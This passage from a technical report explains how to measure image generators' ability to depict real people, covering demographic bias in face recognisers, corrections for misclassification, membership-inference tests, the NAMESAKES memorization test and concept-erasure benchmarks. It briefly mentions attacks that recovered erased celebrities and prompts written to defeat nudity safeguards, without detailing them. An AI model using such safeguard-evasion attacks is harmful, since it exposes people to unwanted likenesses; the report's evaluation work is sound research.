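The effects of ancestry, sex and age appear to compound. Multiplying the three averages for the top ten gives about 307, close to the 358 for the most extreme pair of groups. The most accurate algorithm wrongly matched about one pair in 15,000 among the Eastern European men and about one in 50 among the older West African women. Even the men's rate is about twice the nominal overall rate of one in 33,000, presumably because the overall rate includes pairs of people who differ in sex, age or region. A tester who relies on an overall FMR may therefore understate the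 error for every group.

The ratio of 358 is less certain than the ratios for broader groups, because narrow groups have fewer photographs and dividing one noisy estimate by another adds to the noise. The Federation of American Scientists also warns that cameras and lighting vary between countries, and that a photograph filed under the wrong name can look like a false match. The chief scientist of a leading face recognition company told the Federation that the firm finds a factor of only about 1.5 between racial groups in practice. That figure comes from an interested party and has no published data to support it, but the ratio does depend on the threshold and the photographs.

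Algorithms with similar overall accuracy can also differ greatly in their error rates for the worst-affected group. *A Critical Choice*, the vendor Paravision's own reading of NIST's table, gives the company's algorithm an FMR of 0.00086, or about one in 1,160, for its worst group. Biometric Update's *Paravision emphasizes importance of FMR Max in fight against biometric bias* dates the comparison to June 2024 and reports that the next best of the 25 most accurate vendors had a worst-group rate more than five times as high. Paravision had an obvious reason to publicise this measure, but the underlying figures are NIST's.

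Greater accuracy has not reliably narrowed the gaps either. The Federation followed successive algorithms from eight companies. Toshiba, Idemia and Rank One reduced their ratios for ancestry, sex and age over time, but SenseTime's ratios grew and the other companies had mixed results.

In a gallery search, the false-match rate also depends on how many people from each group are in the gallery. NIST's slides describe a search algorithm that produced false matches about 200 times as often for East Asian women as for Eastern European women, and about 19 times as often for West African women. The gallery contained 94,115 East Asian women, 27,994 Eastern European women and 10,675 West African women. If nearly all false matches were with women from the same region, adjusting for group size changes those ratios to roughly 60 and 50. On that assumption, the algorithm was nearly as prone to confuse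 two West African women as two East Asian women, and the false-match rate for West African women was lower mainly because the gallery contained fewer of them.

### Tests on generated and degraded pictures

NIST tests mostly commercial algorithms on photographs of real people, whereas likeness tests usually run freely available recognisers on generated pictures. *Demographic bias and likelihood-ratio calibration in forensic face comparison* (Geradts, 2026) came closer to the conditions of likeness tests by testing one commercial system and seven open recognisers on 4,991 invented people. Geradts, of the Netherlands Forensic Institute, wanted to know how far courts can trust face comparisons made from security camera images.

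Image generators created a passport photo of each person from a description that specified one of 18 ancestry groups, a gender and an age band. An editing model placed the same person in everyday scenes such as a shop or a street at night. Geradts then degraded those pictures to resemble security-camera stills, with faces about 64 or 32 pixels wide, and also simulated short videos. This produced 689,484 comparisons. When a comparison involved two different people, they always had the same ancestry and gender. Geradts set a separate threshold for each type of picture to give an overall FMR of 0.1%.

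Face-matching errors hardly differed between groups on passport photos. On stills and video, false matches were two to three times as common as average among people described as South Asian, Southeast Asian, Indonesian or Afro-Caribbean, and almost absent among Europeans. The false-match rate for women was 1.4 times the rate for men, and the rate for people aged 60 to 74 was twice the average. The commercial system missed 17.1% of same-person pairs on stills and 44.0% on video.

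Geradts's method may have produced the apparently reassuring passport result. Before testing, Geradts removed any person whose passport photo scored 0.5 or more against another person's on ArcFace, one of the eight recognisers. This removed the lookalikes who would have caused false matches between passport photos. NIST found large differences between groups on high-quality portraits of real people, and Geradts also found them on undegraded photographs when checking real faces.

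One check used FairFace, a collection of real faces in seven racial categories. The commercial system's false match rate was 8.7 times as high for Indian faces as for White ones. For the open recognisers, the rate in the highest group was 2.8 to 3.6 times the rate in the lowest. Reducing the photographs to security-camera quality raised that ratio only to between 3.2 and 3.9, so testers can't remove the problem just by using sharp pictures.

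Geradts also used two photo collections labelled by identity, Balanced Faces in the Wild (BFW) and Racial Faces in the Wild (RFW). The table gives each group's FMR as a multiple of the average, across six open recognisers.

| Group | BFW | RFW |
|---|---|---|
| Indian | 1.70 | 1.14 |
| Asian | 1.41 | 1.07 |
| Black or African | 0.72 | 1.63 |
| White | 0.17 | 0.13 |

In both collections, recognisers make by far the fewest false matches among White faces, but the results for other groups differ. The false-match rate for Black faces was below average in BFW but the highest of any group in RFW, so a tester cannot assume that a correction for one group based on one collection will work elsewhere.

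Image quality explained little of the difference between groups on the invented faces. When Geradts adjusted for quality, gender, age, glasses, headwear and facial hair, the effect of ancestry on scores for pairs of different people fell only from 0.42 to 0.35 standard deviations. Newer recognisers were more accurate but no fairer. The newest, a version of AdaFace called KP-RPE, performed best on the edited scenes and stills but had the widest gap between groups on video.

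Geradts expressed that gap as a difference in likelihood ratios, which measure how many times more probable a score is if the two pictures show the same person than if they show different people. Geradts found that using one conversion from scores to likelihood ratios for everybody overstated the evidence for Indonesian faces and understated it for Northern European faces, by a combined factor of more than five. The same similarity score is therefore weaker evidence of a likeness for some groups than for others.

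Face detection can hide differences in matching errors between groups. At its default setting, the commercial system found no face in 22% of the pictures, mostly stills and video frames with small faces. Lowering the minimum face size cut this to 3.3%. A tester who left the default in place would have discarded many of the pictures on which the groups differed most.

### Generators that make some groups look alike

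Some of the gap in Geradts's results came from the generator, which added to whatever bias the recognisers had. With one model, Z-Image-Turbo, the ArcFace filter removed 70% of the West African candidates as near-duplicates of other people, compared with 26% of the Northern European ones. ArcFace may give higher scores to pairs of West African faces, which would exaggerate the difference. To allow for this, Geradts compared each generated group with real faces from the corresponding FairFace group. The generated faces were more alike than the real ones, and this excess was about twice as large for non-white groups as for white groups.

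A second generator, FLUX.2 klein, was given the same descriptions and produced faces that were more alike overall, but their similarity varied less between groups. The gap in likelihood ratios roughly halved, but the direction of the bias stayed the same. Geradts therefore concludes that generated faces can show which groups a recogniser works less well for, but not how large the difference is.

This can distort likeness tests that use names the model doesn't know. If the West African faces the model invents cluster around a few types, a real person who resembles one of them could match many pictures, even though the model never learned that person's face. Twenty such matches would be little better as evidence than one, because they would all come from the same chance resemblance.

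### Agreement with human raters

A recogniser's error rates when comparing photographs do not show how well its scores agree with what viewers see. Alper and colleagues measured this agreement in *NAMESAKES* with 100 celebrities, chosen to balance demographic groups and levels of fame. Online workers saw a real photograph of each celebrity beside a picture that the open model SDXL-Base had generated from the name. They rated each pair from 1 (different person) to 5 (same person), with nine ratings per celebrity. The researchers then calculated the correlation between these ratings and ArcFace's similarity scores.

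| Group | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|
| White | 0.74 |
| Hispanic or Latino | 0.72 |
| Black | 0.44 |
| Asian | 0.36 |
| Men | 0.65 |
| Women | 0.47 |
| Everyone | 0.56 |

ArcFace's scores appear to match human judgement fairly well for White celebrities and poorly for Asian celebrities, but the groups were small. If each racial group had about 25 people, the true correlation with human judgement could plausibly be anywhere from about zero to 0.66 for Asian faces and from 0.49 to 0.88 for White faces.

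The recogniser may not be the only source of the gap. People are worse at recognising faces from ethnic groups other than their own, and the study did not use information about the raters' backgrounds. If most of them were White, their mistakes would lower the correlation for Asian and Black faces. The correlation for Asian faces could also be low if SDXL-Base had learned few of the Asian celebrities, because nearly all their pictures would be poor likenesses and the scores and ratings would vary little. Separating these explanations would require raters from each group and a similar mix of good and bad likenesses for every group.

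### How unequal errors distort a failure rate

The effect of these errors on a published result follows from simple arithmetic. Suppose a safeguard should prevent a model from depicting certain people, and the true rate is the share of test pictures that really do depict them. The recogniser misses some of these pictures, at the false non-match rate (FNMR), and wrongly flags some of the others. The share the tester reports is then

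observed rate = true rate × (1 − FNMR) + (1 − true rate) × false-positive rate

The false-positive rate here is the share of harmless pictures that the whole procedure flags. It equals the FMR if the tester compares each picture with one reference photo, and it is higher if the tester makes several comparisons per picture.

Suppose the safeguard works equally well for two groups, but the recogniser does not. In group A, the recogniser misses 5% of real likenesses and wrongly flags 0.1% of other pictures. In group B, it misses 20% and wrongly flags 2%. These rates are invented but plausible. NIST measured a false-positive rate of 2% for older West African women with the most accurate algorithm it tested, and the commercial system Geradts tested missed 17.1% of same-person pairs on camera stills.

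| True rate in both groups | Observed in group A | Observed in group B |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.1% | 2.0% |
| 5% | 4.8% | 5.9% |
| 30% | 28.6% | 25.4% |

Group B appears less well protected at a true rate of 5%, but group A does at 30%. The order reverses because false positives come from harmless pictures and misses come from real likenesses, so misses affect the results more, relative to false positives, as failures become more common. With these error rates, the two groups appear equally protected at a true rate of about 11%.

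The distortion is worst when a safeguard works perfectly, because every reported failure is then a false positive. The tester would report twenty times as many failures in group B as in group A. Even at a true failure rate of 5%, nearly a third of the pictures flagged in group B would be false positives, compared with about 2% in group A.

### Correcting the reported rate

If the tester knows both error rates, rearranging the formula recovers the true rate:

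true rate = (observed rate − false-positive rate) / (1 − FNMR − false-positive rate)

Correcting group B's observed rate of 5.9% gives (0.059 − 0.02) / (1 − 0.20 − 0.02), or 5%. Correcting group A's observed rate of 4.8% with its own error rates also gives 5%, so the apparent difference disappears.

For each group, the correction requires the observed rate and the two error rates. The tester has to measure the error rates with the same recogniser, threshold and reference photos as in the main test, and on the same kind of generated picture. NIST's and Geradts's figures cannot replace these measurements, because error rates change with the algorithm, the image quality and the generator.

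A tester could measure false positives by asking the model for images of people with invented names and comparing them with reference photos of real people of the same ancestry, sex and age. The invented names must suggest the right background, or the faces will be too easy to tell apart. Alper and colleagues invented names by changing a few letters of real ones, and acknowledge that they did not control for the demographic group each new name suggested.

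Misses are harder to measure because the tester needs generated pictures that definitely depict the person. Testers can recruit volunteers, generate their likenesses from uploaded photographs, and have people who know them confirm which pictures are recognisable. Genuine photographs would be easier to obtain, but they would probably understate the miss rate because generated pictures contain distortions that cameras do not produce.

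Small mistakes in these measurements matter most when failures are rare. If the tester estimated group B's false-positive rate as 1% instead of 2%, the corrected rate would be 6.2%. An estimate of 3% would give 3.8%. The formula gives a negative answer when the observed rate is lower than the estimated false-positive rate. The tester should then report that the test could not distinguish the true rate from zero, with a margin of error that includes the uncertainty in both error rates.

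### Remedies

Correcting the final rate doesn't change the individual verdicts, so a person in group B would still be more likely to get a wrong one. Setting a separate threshold for each group would address the cause of the false positives but increase misses. Suppose a higher threshold for group B cuts its false-positive rate from 2% to 0.1% but raises its misses from 20% to 35%. At a true rate of 30%, the tester would then observe 19.6% in group B and 28.6% in group A, a wider gap than before. In 2019, Grother and colleagues criticised academic studies for comparing groups' misses at equal false match rates when real systems use one threshold for everyone. They recommend reporting both error rates for every group at the threshold in use.

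Group thresholds also require somebody to decide which group each person belongs to. The Federation of American Scientists points out that races are social categories without clear biological boundaries, that many people belong to more than one, and that nobody knows whether error rates differ between, for example, Vietnamese and Korean people. The studies also use different kinds of labels. NIST uses country of birth, FairFace's labels come from annotators' impressions, Alper and colleagues used a language model's research into each celebrity, and Geradts used the descriptions given to the generator. Geradts also tried to sort the photographs in Labeled Faces in the Wild into groups with an automatic classifier, but gave up because it was only 54% accurate.

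Geradts opposes separate calibration by group in court cases, partly because it would make a suspect's race part of the calculation of evidence and partly because it did not improve overall accuracy. The objection is weaker for a safeguard test, because volunteers can describe their own ancestry and the tester can use those labels only to report results, not to judge any picture.

Score normalisation adjusts the verdicts without labels. In the version Geradts calls top-100 T-norm, the software compares the test picture with 600 unrelated faces of mixed origin and takes the 100 highest scores. It subtracts their mean from the picture's score against the intended person, then divides by their standard deviation. Suppose two pictures each score 0.30 against their intended person. If the first picture's 100 highest scores against unrelated faces average 0.20 with a standard deviation of 0.04,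 its adjusted score is 2.5. If the second picture's average is 0.12 with the same standard deviation, its adjusted score is 4.5. The second picture is stronger evidence of a match because its score is further above those of unrelated faces.

On Geradts's simulated video, normalisation cut the ratio between the highest and lowest groups' false match rates from 33 to 12 and reduced misses from 53% to 30%. On real FairFace photographs at camera quality, the ratio fell from 3.2–3.9 to 1.8–2.3. The gap between women and men narrowed on FairFace but grew slightly on BFW. The method also introduced new errors on a small set of real surveillance photographs, giving 4% to 7% of different-person pairs likelihood ratios that favoured a match. Normalising with all 600 faces instead of the top 100 worked well on those photographs. Normalisation is worth trying, but the tester has to measure false matches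 and misses again afterwards.

Using several recognisers guards against errors specific to one of them, but it won't remove a bias they share. In Geradts's study, 15 of the 18 ancestry groups deviated from the average in the same direction on all seven systems with complete results. Averaging those systems would leave most of the bias in place. Requiring all of them to agree on a match would reduce false positives but increase misses. A tester would gain more by choosing recognisers with different patterns of error, for example by including one that does well on East Asian faces.

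Human checks can help, depending on who does them. Grother considers algorithms far better than people at comparing unfamiliar faces, especially when the people are tired, untrained or looking at a group they rarely see. People may have the advantage with faces they know well. The Federation reports that reviewers miss many of the errors algorithms make, and that adding a person's judgement can make the result less accurate. Friends or relatives of the person depicted are therefore better reviewers than strangers.

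The reviewers also need to see pictures that the recogniser did not flag. In the example with a true rate of 30%, perfect reviewers who saw only flagged pictures would remove every false positive but recover none of the misses. The observed rates would become 28.5% for group A and 24.0% for group B, so the false gap would grow from 3.2 percentage points to 4.5. Reviewing a random sample of the unflagged pictures would let the tester estimate the misses in each group and correct for them.

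## Testing whether a model has memorized a person, and whether removal worked

An image model can reproduce a person from its training data by copying a particular photograph almost exactly or by generating the person's face in new scenes. Researchers have called both memorization, but they need different tests. The second kind, identity memorization, matters more for misuse because an abuser usually wants new pictures of the victim.

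### Copying a photograph

Early studies looked for copies of training images, and *Diffusion Art or Digital Forgery?* (2022) found that the open model Stable Diffusion sometimes reproduced them outright. In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023), Nasr, Hayes and colleagues took the captions of the 350,000 most duplicated images in Stable Diffusion's training set and generated 500 pictures from each, 175 million in all. Different random starting points normally give different pictures, so they looked for captions where at least ten of the 500 were nearly identical. Comparing pixels with the training images confirmed 94 copies, and a check by eye raised the total to 109. The main subject in 58% of these was a recognisable person.

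That is very few images, and most of them had at least 100 near-duplicates in the training data. Google's larger model Imagen copied more, reproducing 23 of the 1,000 most duplicated images and 3 of 500 unusual images that each occurred only once in its training set. Someone with a single picture online therefore has a small risk of a model copying it.

Nasr and colleagues deliberately excluded the ability to draw a person's face from their definition of memorization. When asked for a photograph of Barack Obama, Stable Diffusion produced a clearly recognizable picture of him, but they did not count it as memorized because it did not closely match any training photograph. A developer could therefore remove duplicate training images until a search for close matches found none, and the model might still draw Obama on request.

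### How many photographs it takes to learn a face

Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?*, estimated how many training images of a person a model needs before it can draw them. They counted the training images that showed each of 400 celebrities and 400 politicians. Only about 60% of the images whose captions mentioned a person's name actually showed that person. They then generated 1,000 pictures of each person, scored them against the training photographs, and looked for the number of training images at which scores jumped. The jump came at 364 images for celebrities and 234 for politicians in Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 1.5, and at 527 and 369 in version 2.1.

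These figures describe a group and may not hold for one person. The model drew the actor Thandiwe Newton fairly well, though only 172 images used that name. Another 12,177 used the spelling Thandie, which the model's text encoder (the part that turns words into numbers) represents almost identically. Cacee Cobb had 706 images but was alone in only six of them, and the model drew her badly. Verma and colleagues suspect that when several people share a picture, the model has trouble learning which face belongs to the name.

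These models are therefore unlikely to produce a private person's likeness from a name that appears in only a handful of captions. Outsiders can't repeat the count for a commercial model unless its developer publishes the training data.

### Finding out who was in the training data

Some people want to know whether a developer used their photographs, regardless of what the model can now draw. Membership inference methods estimate whether a given image was in the training data. Diffusion models, the most common kind of image generator in these studies, learn by removing noise from training images, and they tend to do this slightly better on images they were trained on than on new ones. Nasr and colleagues measured this difference on small models they had trained themselves. Their test caught 71% of the training images while wrongly flagging 1% of the others.

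At those rates, the test's hits are less reliable when few of the candidates were in the training set. If 100 of 10,000 photographs were in it, the test would flag 71 of those and 99 of the rest, so fewer than half of its hits would be right. The test also requires the model's weights (its internal numbers) and a set of similar models for comparison. Training these models is cheap for tiny pictures, but training a single large model costs millions of dollars.

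*Model Will Tell* (2024) hides the face in a photograph, has the model restore it, and treats a close restoration as a sign that the photograph was in the training set. A close restoration is weaker evidence for celebrities, since a model trained on other photographs of them might also restore their faces well in a photograph it wasn't trained on. *GenAI Confessions* (2025) tests one image or a set of images and requires no knowledge of the model's internals.

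*Identity-Focused Inference and Extraction Attacks on Diffusion Models* (Vora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to test whether a model was trained on any photograph of a person, even one the tester doesn't have. The tester covers the eyes, nose or mouth in several pictures of the person and measures how consistently the model reconstructs the covered features. The method succeeded up to 92% of the time, but the models had been trained only on standard face collections, which are far smaller than the web collections used to train general-purpose generators.

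Each image has less effect on a model trained on billions of others, so its use in training is harder to detect. According to *Dataset Inference for Data Provenance and Privacy Auditing in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), tests on single items do not significantly beat guessing on large general-purpose models as their training sets grow. Researchers therefore combine weak signals from many items, which works better for a photo agency than for a private person with thirty pictures. *Difficulty Calibration Across Time for Membership Inference in Diffusion Models* (2026) warns that a negative result cannot prove a developer left an image out.

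| Test | Question | What the tester needs |
|---|---|---|
| Nasr and colleagues, membership test | Was this image in the training set? | The image, the model's weights and similar models for comparison |
| *GenAI Confessions* | Was this image, or set of images, in the training set? | The images and ordinary use of the generator |
| Vora and colleagues | Was any photograph of this person in the training set? | Photographs of the person and the model's weights |
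| Verma and colleagues | How many images does the model need before it can draw a person? | The training data and ordinary use of the generator |
| Alper and colleagues | Does this name produce a face the model has learned? | The name and ordinary use of the generator, once calibrated |

Knowing whether a person appeared in a model's training data isn't enough to determine whether the model can produce their likeness. A model trained on a crowd photograph probably can't draw someone in the background.

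### NAMESAKES: testing with only a name

Alper and colleagues designed their *NAMESAKES* test for cases where the tester has neither photographs of the person nor access to the model's internals. They started with about 190,000 Wikipedia entries on people and sampled evenly across levels of page views, so that both famous and obscure people were well represented. From this sample, they kept the 1,269 people whose entries had a usable, freely licensed photograph.

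The researchers created a fictitious counterpart for each person. They replaced every part of the person's name with the name in their Wikipedia pool that began with the same letter and had the most similar spelling. Jodie Foster became Jolie Fuster, and Idris Elba became Idrus Elga. None of the altered names belonged to anyone in the pool, so a model should have to invent a face for them.

Each of four open models then drew "a picture of the person" followed by the name, four times for every name. ArcFace converted the faces into embeddings e₁, e₂, …, eₖ, each scaled to length 1, where k is the number of pictures (here four). With ē as their average and r as the embedding of the reference photo, the study uses three measures:

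reference similarity = (e₁·r + e₂·r + … + eₖ·r) / k

dispersion = (‖e₁ − ē‖² + ‖e₂ − ē‖² + … + ‖eₖ − ē‖²) / k

centroid similarity = the highest similarity score between ē and the average embedding of any other name

Reference similarity measures whether the model draws the real person, but it requires a photograph. The aim is to predict it from dispersion and centroid similarity, which don't require one. If a model has learned a face, its four pictures of that person should resemble one another (low dispersion) and differ from its pictures for other names (low centroid similarity). For names it hasn't learned, a model tends to draw similar default faces.

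The invented example below uses embeddings of two numbers instead of 512.

| Picture | Known name | Squared distance from average | Unknown name | Squared distance from average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.02 | (1, 0) | 0.25 |
| 2 | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.02 | (0, 1) | 0.85 |
| 3 | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.02 | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.25 |
| 4 | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.02 | (0.8, −0.6) | 0.85 |
| Average | (0.7, 0.7) | **0.02** | (0.6, 0.3) | **0.55** |

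The known name has a dispersion of 0.02 and the unknown name 0.55. Because all the embeddings have length 1, the dispersion of four pictures always equals 0.75 × (1 − their mean similarity to one another). Altered names had an average dispersion of 0.58 on the model SDXL-Base, so the mean similarity between pictures of the same name was about 0.23. Pictures of different people usually score lower. A fabricated face therefore stays partly constant from one picture to the next, presumably because the name suggests a sex and an ethnicity.

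For each model, Alper and colleagues fitted a formula that predicts reference similarity from dispersion and centroid similarity, and checked it on names left out of the fitting. They also trained a classifier to separate real names from altered ones. Its AUC is the chance that it ranks a random real name above a random altered one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| | SDXL-Base | SDXL-Turbo | Flux1-Dev | Flux1-Schnell |
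|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained by dispersion alone | 0.55 | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| By centroid similarity alone | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.19 |
| By both | 0.58 | 0.44 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| AUC, all names | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| AUC, more famous half | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| AUC, less famous half | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.68 |

The test works better for surveying many names than for judging one. Where it explains 58% of the variance in people's reference similarity, its typical error for one person is still about 65% of the error from guessing the average for everybody. Where it explains 33%, that proportion is about 82%. The researchers advise against treating the result as conclusive for an individual.

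The classifier does better on famous names, as expected if it detects memorization. For the least famous tenth, its AUC was 0.41 to 0.56, close to chance. The altered names are also an imperfect substitute for unknown names. On SDXL-Base, they had higher dispersion than random combinations of ordinary first and last names (0.58 against 0.55), although the model should have memorized neither. Odd spelling alone may therefore make pictures vary more, which would make the classifier look more accurate than it is. Thandiwe Newton's case suggests an error in the other direction, because a name that is one letter off can still produce the real person's face.

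The number of pictures per name and the wording of the prompt also affect the results. Using two pictures per name instead of four lowered the explained variance from 0.58 to 0.49 on SDXL-Base and from 0.35 to 0.25 on Flux1-Dev. Shortening the prompt to "the person" and the name lowered the explained variance from 0.44 to 0.35 on SDXL-Turbo.

The formula's predictions were also worse for some groups. On Flux1-Dev, the explained variance was 0.44 for men and 0.15 for women, and on SDXL-Base it was 0.60 for White people and 0.39 for Black people. The classifier showed no such pattern, and on SDXL-Base it did best on Black people's names, with an AUC of 0.96. Part of the gap may come from ArcFace, which supplies the reference similarity that the formula predicts. ArcFace's scores agreed less well with human ratings for women and Black people.

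### Low variety without memory

A model can generate nearly the same face four times without having memorized a real person. One cause is distillation, which trains a fast model to produce in a few steps what a slower one produces in many. In this study, SDXL-Turbo took four steps per picture and Flux1-Schnell took one, compared with 20 for SDXL-Base and Flux1-Dev. Distilled models produce less varied pictures in general, so low dispersion is weaker evidence that they have memorized the person named. A cut-off from one model won't work on another, and fitting the formula to a new model requires reference photos of other people, but not of the person being tested.

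Some generators also give people from the same group similar faces, as Geradts found with West African faces. Suppose unknown names from group A have a dispersion of about 0.45, and unknown names from group B about 0.58. A cut-off of 0.50 would class nearly everyone in group A as memorized. Centroid similarity should reveal the mistake, since those names would share an average face, but only if the comparison pool contains enough people from group A. *NAMESAKES* has 938 White people but only 73 Black people. A safer comparison would use invented names that suggest the same ancestry, sex and age as the tested name.

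The face a model consistently generates for a name may also belong to somebody else, for example when two people share the name. Someone testing the machine-learning researcher Michael Jordan would probably get the basketball player every time. Low dispersion suggests that the model has a fixed face for a name, but establishing whose face it is requires a reference photo. In the invented example, the known name has a dispersion of 0.02 whichever photo is used, but its reference similarity is 0.98 for a photo with the embedding (0.6, 0.8) and 0.14 for one with the embedding (0.8, −0.6).

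High dispersion does not rule out a likeness either. If a model draws the person recognisably in one picture out of twenty, a test of four pictures has only about a 19% chance of including a recognisable one, but an abuser can keep generating pictures until one appears.

SDXL and Flux1 date from 2023 and 2024, but a tester could also run the procedure on a 2026 product because it requires only pictures. The result would then apply to the whole product, not just the image model. If a language model expands the name into a physical description, or a web search supplies a photograph, the four faces will match even if the image model has memorized nothing. If the product refuses the name, there are no faces to compare. A developer has to know where the face came from to remove it, though a victim may not care.

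Studies of removal give some evidence about other models, because they first record what the unaltered model can draw. In *GEM* (2026), the unaltered FLUX model made 100 pictures each of Albert Einstein and Angela Merkel, and all of them counted as showing the right person. In *NAMESAKES*, however, pictures of the comedian Casey Wilson scored above 0.37 on the SDXL models and below 0.07 on the Flux ones. Flux may be able to draw the very famous and few others. *Where Concept Erasure Should Occur* (2026) tests five public figures on the open video models CogVideoX-2B and Wan2.2-5B, and *Z-Erase* tests celebrities on the newer open image model Z-Image. These studies alter the models directly, which outsiders can't do with ChatGPT or Gemini.

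### Scoring removal

Concept erasure alters a trained model so that prompting it with a person's name no longer produces their face. The standard test, from *MACE*, uses the GIPHY Celebrity Detector to calculate two figures. Erased accuracy is the share of images prompted with an erased name for which the detector's top match is still that person, so it should be low. Retained accuracy is the same share for celebrities the developer wanted to keep, so it should stay high.

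A method can do well on one figure by failing on the other. In *GEM*'s comparison, the rival method EraseFlow removed its target from every picture, but the share of pictures that still showed the three people it should have kept fell from 100% to about 31%. Researchers therefore often combine the two figures into an overall score, the harmonic mean:

overall score = 2 × (1 − erased accuracy) × retained accuracy / ((1 − erased accuracy) + retained accuracy)

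A picture with no face counts as a success, so a model that produced only grey squares would have an erased accuracy of zero, the best possible score. The share of pictures with a detectable face shows how much of the apparent success comes from broken images.

### Erasing one, five and ten celebrities

*TEA* (Farashah, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports all of these figures for Stable Diffusion 1.4. Its method, also called TEA, changes only the text encoder. For each celebrity, a language model wrote ten prompts that include the person and, for each prompt, five harmless counterparts. A second network learned to distinguish the two kinds of prompt using the encoder's output, while the encoder learned to make them indistinguishable. A penalty kept the encoder's representations of the harmless prompts close to the originals.

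The test had three versions, which erased one, five or ten people. The first erased Melania Trump. The second erased Adam Driver, Adriana Lima, Amber Heard, Amy Adams and Andrew Garfield, and the third erased those five plus Angelina Jolie, Anjelica Huston, Anna Faris, Anna Kendrick and Anne Hathaway. Each version produced 250 pictures of the erased people and 2,500 of 100 other celebrities, who were the same in all three versions.

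After TEA, the detector recognised fewer than 1% of the pictures of erased people (at most two of the 250) in all three versions. Retained accuracy was 89.8% for the unaltered model, 89.7% with one person erased and 82.6% with ten. The table compares TEA with six earlier methods.

| Method | Pictures of erased people that contain a face | Other results |
|---|---|---|
| TEA | At least 96.8% | Under 1% of pictures of erased people recognised |
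| GLoCE | Over 98% | 5.2% recognised with five or ten people erased |
| UCE | Over 98% | Other celebrities suffer as the number erased grows |
| SAFREE | 90.0% to 94.0% | More erased people stay recognisable as the number grows |
| DES | 75.2% with ten erased | Keeps fewer other celebrities than TEA |
| AdvUnlearn | 70.8% with one, 82.8% with five | Keeps fewer other celebrities than TEA |
| ESD | 66.0% to 73.6% | Other celebrities suffer as the number erased grows |

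With ESD, more than a quarter of the pictures had no detectable face, so its erased accuracy overstates how well it removed people's identities.

The overall score can rank a method above one that protects the erased people better. With ten people erased, TEA scores about 0.90. GLoCE barely affects other celebrities and scores slightly higher, at most about 0.92, but it leaves 13 recognisable pictures out of 250, so anyone trying to protect the erased people would prefer TEA.

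Farashah and colleagues attacked six altered models with full access to them and recovered erased celebrities from all six, though at most 4% of attempts on TEA succeeded. Low erased accuracy on ordinary prompts therefore shows that the model no longer produces the face from those prompts, but does not show that the face is gone.

The sample of people is also narrow. All ten names in the largest version begin with A, and eight belong to women. *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models* (2026) erases the same ten people, so developers may be tuning their methods to a short list. Ten people, with 25 pictures each, are too few to show whether erasure works equally well across groups. The person in the one-person version isn't in the longer lists, so comparing that version with the longer ones can't isolate the effect of erasing more people.

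### Other ways to score removal

Some studies don't use a face classifier. Upman, Jain and Gowda (2026, *Erasing Without Collateral Damage*) erase Bruce Lee, Marilyn Monroe and Melania Trump and measure success with the CLIP score, which rates how well a picture fits a text. Verma and colleagues warn that such general-purpose measures cannot reliably distinguish two people's faces. A picture of Monroe without her usual hair and dress might score low even if she is still recognisable.

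Pham, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearn in Context*, use a GPT model as the judge and also check whether the rest of the scene is preserved. They note that erasing Barack Obama may also suppress things often pictured with him, such as a business suit or the American flag. Z-Erase adds human raters, who assess how cleanly the person has been removed and whether the rest of the picture is intact.

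In *Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Shi, Farashah and colleagues (2026) request pictures that contain an erased and a retained celebrity together. They also show that erasing a concept can damage the model's pictures of closely related ones. When the *MACE* method erased one breed of dog, the Chesapeake Bay retriever, a classifier recognised only 43% of the pictures of other breeds. If the same is true of faces, erasing one person could spoil the model's pictures of people who resemble them, and an average over 100 assorted celebrities might hide the damage.

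None of these measures comes with a threshold for how low the figure should be after erasure. A natural target is the false-positive rate, which is how often pictures made under invented names of similar background match the person's reference photos. The *NAMESAKES* dispersion measure is less suitable here. *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models* redirects every erased name to the word "celebrity". If that word tends to produce one stock face, dispersion would stay low even after the real face had gone.

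### Why these results do not carry over

Stable Diffusion 1.4, released in 2022, uses one text encoder to process prompts. Stable Diffusion 3.5 has three and FLUX.1-dev has two, and both use a different design for the part that generates the image. Farashah and colleagues didn't test the removal of celebrities on these newer models, but they did test the removal of nudity. On prompts written to defeat safeguards, TEA cut the average share of images flagged as nude from 93% to 1% on Stable Diffusion 1.4, from 43% to 7% on Stable Diffusion 3.5, and from 66% to 25% on FLUX. For FLUX, the researchers reused encoders they had altered for Stable Diffusion 3.5, without further training.

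Part of the FLUX figure also reflects mistakes by the automated judge, a nudity detector that flagged many clothed people. On one set of pictures from the unaltered FLUX, it flagged 68%, while a second judge flagged 12% of the same pictures. The GIPHY detector could likewise make more mistakes on a newer model's pictures.

Removing the link between a name and a face also doesn't stop a model from copying the face from an uploaded photograph or one found through web search. Farashah and colleagues leave open whether fine-tuning could teach the model the face again after their method removes it. When the developer keeps the model private, outsiders can check only what the product returns, so they can't tell whether the developer erased the link or filtered the name.

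These tests are a poor fit for private people. The benchmark uses celebrities because the original model draws them well and the detector recognises them. For a typical private person, the model has no link between name and face to erase and the detector has no name to return, so a tester who ran the celebrity protocol would record a success before anyone had altered the model. Many private people also share a name with hundreds of others, so erasing the name would affect all of them. The cases in between, such as a local politician with a few hundred captioned photographs, are the ones where a model might have a partial likeness worth removing, but the celebrity benchmark includes nobody like that.

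## Testing what image generators do when asked for a named person

Outsiders can rarely tell whether a developer has removed a person's face from a commercial model, but they can type the person's name and look at the picture. The result depends on the product's filters and the company's current rules as well as on the image model. Developers and outside groups both run such tests, and their results can differ widely. For political images, OpenAI reported a failure rate of 0.35% in September 2026, while a company that tracks misinformation reported 80% in October.

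### Running the test

The tester begins with a list of people. Developers are most likely to have put film stars and heads of state on a blocklist (a list of words that trigger a refusal), so a test limited to those names overstates how well the product protects people. Including local politicians, journalists and private volunteers makes the test harder. The list should also include some invented names, to measure how often matches occur by chance.

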